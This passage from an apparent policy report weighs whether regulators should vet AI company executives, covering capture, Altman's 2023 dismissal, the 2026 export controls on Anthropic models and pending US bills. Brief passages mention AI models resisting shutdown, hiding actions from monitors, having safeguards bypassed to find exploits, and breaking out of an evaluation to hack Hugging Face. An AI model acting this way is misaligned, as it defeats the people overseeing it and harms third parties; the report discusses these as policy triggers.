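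The weakness of fines is also an argument for personal penalties, which a government could impose without approving anyone in advance. The case for prior approval therefore has to rest on harm that cannot be undone, because banning a chief executive after a model has helped someone start an epidemic would do little good. But a check at appointment helps only if something in the candidate's past gives a warning, and Jes Staley's approval at Barclays shows how much it can miss.

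Personal liability may also do less than its supporters hope. When the law firm Linklaters considered whether a senior managers regime would work for online platforms, it cited a survey in which many senior managers in finance rarely thought about the penalties they might face under the UK regime. Banks already had rules on individual accountability before the 2008 crisis, but these did not prevent it. The firm's count of enforcement cases is now out of date, but it was right to doubt that the threat of punishment alone had changed how banks behave.

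### Competence, candidates and capture

Bank regulators can draw on long experience of what a competent bank executive needs to know. AI has no agreed equivalent, and even people who want the same institution disagree about who is qualified to oversee it. Hassabis wants eminent scientists on the board of his standards body. Thomas thinks board members need judgement and political skill, and compares the ideal candidate to an activist investor. A test of deep technical knowledge might exclude a careful manager and admit a reckless researcher.

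A regulator could reply that it can start without a full theory of competence. It could check whether a candidate has committed fraud, seriously breached the rules or lied to officials, and whether they understand the company's own safety commitments. This test would be much weaker than the one for banks and would catch fewer people, but a regulator could at least apply it consistently.

Another worry is that vetting could reduce the supply of candidates. Nguyen and colleagues describe people who can test frontier systems as the scarcest resource, and say that they increasingly work for the companies. Some of the people best able to lead a developer might refuse to undergo an intrusive assessment. Financial firms say this has happened with international recruits to Britain. A long wait for approval could also leave a company without a permanent leader at a dangerous moment. But a chief executive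 does not have to be one of the world's best researchers, and a regulator that rejects only clearly unfit candidates should not shrink the pool by much. Interim appointments, as in British banks, can fill the post until a decision is made.

Capture is harder to answer, especially if an SRO does the vetting. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it did not apply the label to any firm. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the system in which banks paid agencies to rate their securities, which damaged public trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, but Nguyen and colleagues still warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts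 of interest and the board gradually changes its priorities.

Thomas thinks rivalry would help, because developers want their competitors to face scrutiny. That may be true when the SRO tests models. But when it decides who may lead a company, rivalry gives each member a reason to block a strong competitor's chief executive, and a reason to be lenient with the others in the hope of being treated the same way. His plan for majority support from both sides does not solve this problem, because it applies to the SRO's own board.

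A government agency could make the decisions instead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, already prefers a federal agency for models, with the power to block a release from the first day. Civil servants would have no competing product to protect, but they would earn far less than the people they were judging. Thomas suggests that good AI engineers earn about $1 million a year. An agency would also give politicians more influence over the choice of executives. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the federal AI testing centre were reporting informally to the White House.

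### Applying the honesty test to Sam Altman

Vetting also requires officials to judge a person's character on evidence that others dispute. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Its announcement accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and within days he was back. Only one of the six directors kept a seat, as Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, recounts. (Altman's own seat was among the five that changed.)

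The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the events for OpenAI, which published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and did not result from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its full confidence in him.

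If the United States had copied the British test and Altman had needed approval to return, the regulator would first have had to find out what he told the directors and what he left out. The board was in a position to know, but its announcement accused him without giving details. Officials would have needed the emails and minutes, and interviews with Altman and the directors who dismissed him.

British officials would then have had to decide whether any lack of candour by Altman was dishonest. People can fail to be candid because they forget something, present it favourably, or lie. The officials would have asked whether he knew he was giving a misleading picture and whether he did it repeatedly. No public evidence about Altman was as definite as the emails that contradicted Staley's letter.

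The WilmerHale findings would have helped him, particularly on safety and finances. But the firm was judging whether the old board could dismiss him and whether it had to, whereas a British regulator may approve a candidate only if satisfied that the person is fit and proper. The regulator would have had to decide how much weight to give a review the company commissioned, and whether to insist on seeing the evidence behind the summary.

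Timing would also have been a problem, because if OpenAI had applied on the day Altman returned, the three-month limit would have run out about two weeks before the summary appeared. The regulator could have approved him for a limited period while it investigated. It would also have known that a refusal might cause most of the staff to resign. In principle that threat should not count, since the honesty criterion concerns the candidate's conduct, but officials might not have been able to ignore it.

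### Founders who control the board

OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but he was back within a week. Directors elsewhere may be weaker. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Supporters of vetting see the weakness of boards as a reason for an outside check. But a regulator might achieve little by refusing to approve a founder as chief executive, since a founder who controls the shareholder vote could appoint a loyal substitute and keep making the decisions.

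Banking law partly addresses this problem. In Britain, anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank needs approval from the PRA, which considers their reputation. An AI law could vet controlling owners in the same way. But the founders already own their shares, and making them sell a company they built, or give up their votes in it, is a much harsher step than refusing someone a job at a bank. There are also so few companies at the frontier that legislators would know exactly who the rule would affect.

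## Government action and bills in 2026, and whom they bind

In June 2026 the US government took one company's most advanced AI models out of public use, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. While the administration was deciding how to respond, some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

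President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones to cover. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

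The disclaimer limits only what agencies may do under that one section. The order's final section leaves their existing legal powers intact, including export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The June export controls

On 12 June the department imposed controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a related model for general use. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the reason was that the government had seen a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

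On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Four days later the department dropped the licence requirement altogether after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to a later article in Fortune (2026).

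On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

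### Was this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. In the think tank's view, OpenAI agreed to the government's request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

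For 18 days Anthropic faced a licence requirement in the ordinary legal sense, though under export law and for models already on the market. OpenAI's case is less clear, because no law stopped it from launching GPT-5.6 in June and nobody outside the talks knows what the government would have done if it had refused. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as wanting the government as a customer.

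The administration describes all this as voluntary collaboration, plus one urgent response to a security problem. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the lack of rules. A drug company knows what to submit to the FDA and can contest a refusal, whereas an AI developer in August 2026 could read the framework before deciding whether to volunteer only if officials showed it a copy. Thomas thinks neither the developers nor the government believe the improvised approach is working.

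As far as is publicly known, these measures placed no duty on any executive. The government dealt with the companies, and no official is known to have asked who ran them.

### Using approval against critics

The Center for American Progress argues that an administration that can hold back a model can use that power to punish a company. The think tank does not extend this argument to vetting leaders, but an administration that could also reject a chief executive could punish an individual critic. Since February the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic, which had tried to negotiate the terms on which the military would use its AI on classified systems. The administration has gone to court to defend labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Without public rules, the think tank warns, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early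 access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. They could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

The danger would be greater in vetting people than in testing models. A second team of experts can repeat a test of whether a model helps hackers, but honesty and reputation are matters of judgement, and a hostile official could find something to use against almost anyone who has run a large company. In Altman's case, a regulator could have cited the OpenAI board's statement against him or the WilmerHale review in his favour.

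The events of June are weak evidence that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. Officials had a specific technical reason for acting against Fable 5, they lifted the controls in under three weeks, and they also held back OpenAI, even though it had signed a defence contract. Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received a request, but Fable 5 was already in use and GPT-5.6 was not. The episode does show how hard it is for outsiders to tell a security decision from retaliation when the government keeps its standards secret.

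A supporter of vetting could reply that governments don't need a vetting law to push out an executive. An official could make someone's departure a condition of clearing a model, and the company might never disclose it. A law with a defined test and a right of appeal would make such pressure easier to challenge. But it would also give the government a lawful way to remove executives whom it might otherwise hesitate to pressure in secret.

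### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The traditional American protection against this kind of abuse is an agency whose leaders the president can't easily dismiss. In 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In the resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that any agency supervising AI will follow the party in power, wherever in the government Congress puts it.

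He would therefore rely on the board of an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This would only partly protect decisions about executives, because a political appointee at the supervising agency could still overrule the board before a case reached court.

The Center for American Progress proposes other safeguards for restrictions on models: mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a power for Congress to override a restriction. Each would work differently for a decision about a person.

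Published criteria would help most if they were a narrow list of provable facts, such as a fraud conviction. Such a list would disqualify fewer people than a general test of integrity, but it would give a hostile official much less discretion.

Courts could overturn a refusal that had no evidence behind it, but judges tend to defer to the government when it cites national security, as it almost certainly would. Courts are also slow, and a candidate who wins after two years has usually lost the job by then. Congress could reduce the harm from delay by letting a sitting chief executive keep the job during the appeal, unless the regulator persuaded a judge that this was dangerous.

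A congressional override looks the least useful. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't reverse an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. An override would therefore usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A vote on one person's fitness would also be at least as political as the decision it was meant to correct.

### The bills in Congress

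Several bills would write government powers over frontier models into law. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day in July. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new agency has written rules.

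| Bill | What triggers government action | Who decides | How it reaches individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Commerce secretary | Disclosure of large owners; up to 10 years in prison for wilfully breaking an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident such as loss of control, at a company earning at least $500 million a year from very large models | Homeland security secretary | Can compel testimony; fines fall on the company |
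| Senate draft | An advanced model that officials judge unsafe | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Unknown, as negotiators have published no text |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Building superintelligence, or breaking the pause | A new cabinet-level agency | Up to 20 years in prison |

### Owners and signatures

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to making developers identify who is behind them. It would require a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. This resembles an entity licence, but the Commerce Department could not refuse a company that filled in the form truthfully and paid the fee.

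The FRONTIER Act would require a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer would have to name only those who own 50% or more. Meta might not have to name Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls the company through special shares and owns much less than half of it. The Act would give the government no power to act on these disclosures, whereas British regulators can block a prospective large shareholder in a bank.

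Each developer would also name three contacts, and the first would receive official inquiries. Nobody at the developer would have to certify that a safety report was true. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had given its senior safety staff enough authority, and this check could expose a chief executive who ignored them. But the auditor would not judge whether any of these people were honest or competent.

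The bill is stricter about the outsiders who check developers. The largest companies would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. To get its licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and describe its staff's technical qualifications. Its lead partner would sign each report and certify that it was accurate and left out nothing material. Requiring a developer's chief executive to sign a similar certification would be simple, and would make it much harder for the executive to blame a subordinate later.

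The AI Kill Switch Act has no rules on owners or managers. It would let officials demand documents and question people under oath, so an executive could face punishment for lying to investigators. Neither House bill would let anyone bar a person from running an AI company.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could request a hearing where the secretary would have to justify it. A final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days.

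These rules would have made the June restrictions easier to understand, but not necessarily shorter. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, and 45 days is more than twice as long as the controls on Anthropic lasted. A cabinet member whom the president can dismiss would make the decision and appoint the bill's new under secretary for AI security.

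The bill tries to stop officials from bypassing its procedures. Its emergency section would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. An administration might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, and a judge would then have to decide what the real reason was.

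The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown only after a model had resisted being switched off, hidden its actions from a monitor, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage without anyone intending it. Companies that defied an order would pay up to $20 million a day. Companies could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, or challenge it in a federal appeals court.

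The definition excludes incidents during structured testing. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI could have argued that this exception applied. The government would answer that a test in a controlled environment ends when the model leaves that environment.

### Prison is not vetting

Criminal penalties give executives a personal reason to obey, because they could go to prison. The FRONTIER Act makes it a crime to wilfully break an emergency order or direct someone else to break one, so a chief executive who told an engineer to break an order would also be liable. The offence applies only once an order exists, so a chief executive who hid alarming test results before the government knew of any danger would not commit it.

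The bill also would not add a personal penalty for misleading the public. It forbids a developer to make knowingly false statements in its published safety reports, but the fine of up to $1 million a day falls on the company. Existing federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency. That should cover a false incident report sent to the Commerce Department, but it is less certain to cover a false statement on the company's website. In Britain, the FCA was able to ban Staley for a misleading letter without a conviction.

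Prosecutors have to prove a defined act beyond reasonable doubt, usually to a jury, while a regulator that vets candidates can reject one without such proof. The criminal standard better protects innocent people, including critics of the government, but it also lets an executive whom colleagues rightly distrust keep the job until someone proves a crime. A president can also pardon federal offenders, so the threat of prison may mean less to an executive with friends in the White House.

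Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It would apply to anyone who tried to break or get around the ban, which could include junior researchers as well as chief executives. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The summary contains nothing about barring people from the industry. Its definition of superintelligence is too broad for a criminal law, because prosecutors might apply it to systems many people would call ordinary frontier models.

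Britain has a similar proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. The bill would create criminal offences but, like most private members' bills, has little chance of becoming law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Where the bills stand

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, so they will control the committees that decide which versions get a hearing. Trump could still veto any bill that passes, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as opposed to regulation.

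The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further action. The AI Kill Switch Act has not had a vote either. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill on 16 September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it, the Sanders-Casar ban or Senator Hawley's safety bill. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were then pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

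The Senate draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It might also let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Another bill would make developers give the NSA access to their models but would not let the agency veto a release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* calls this a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing.

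State legislatures have moved faster, and California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes this approach as the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three laws as targets.
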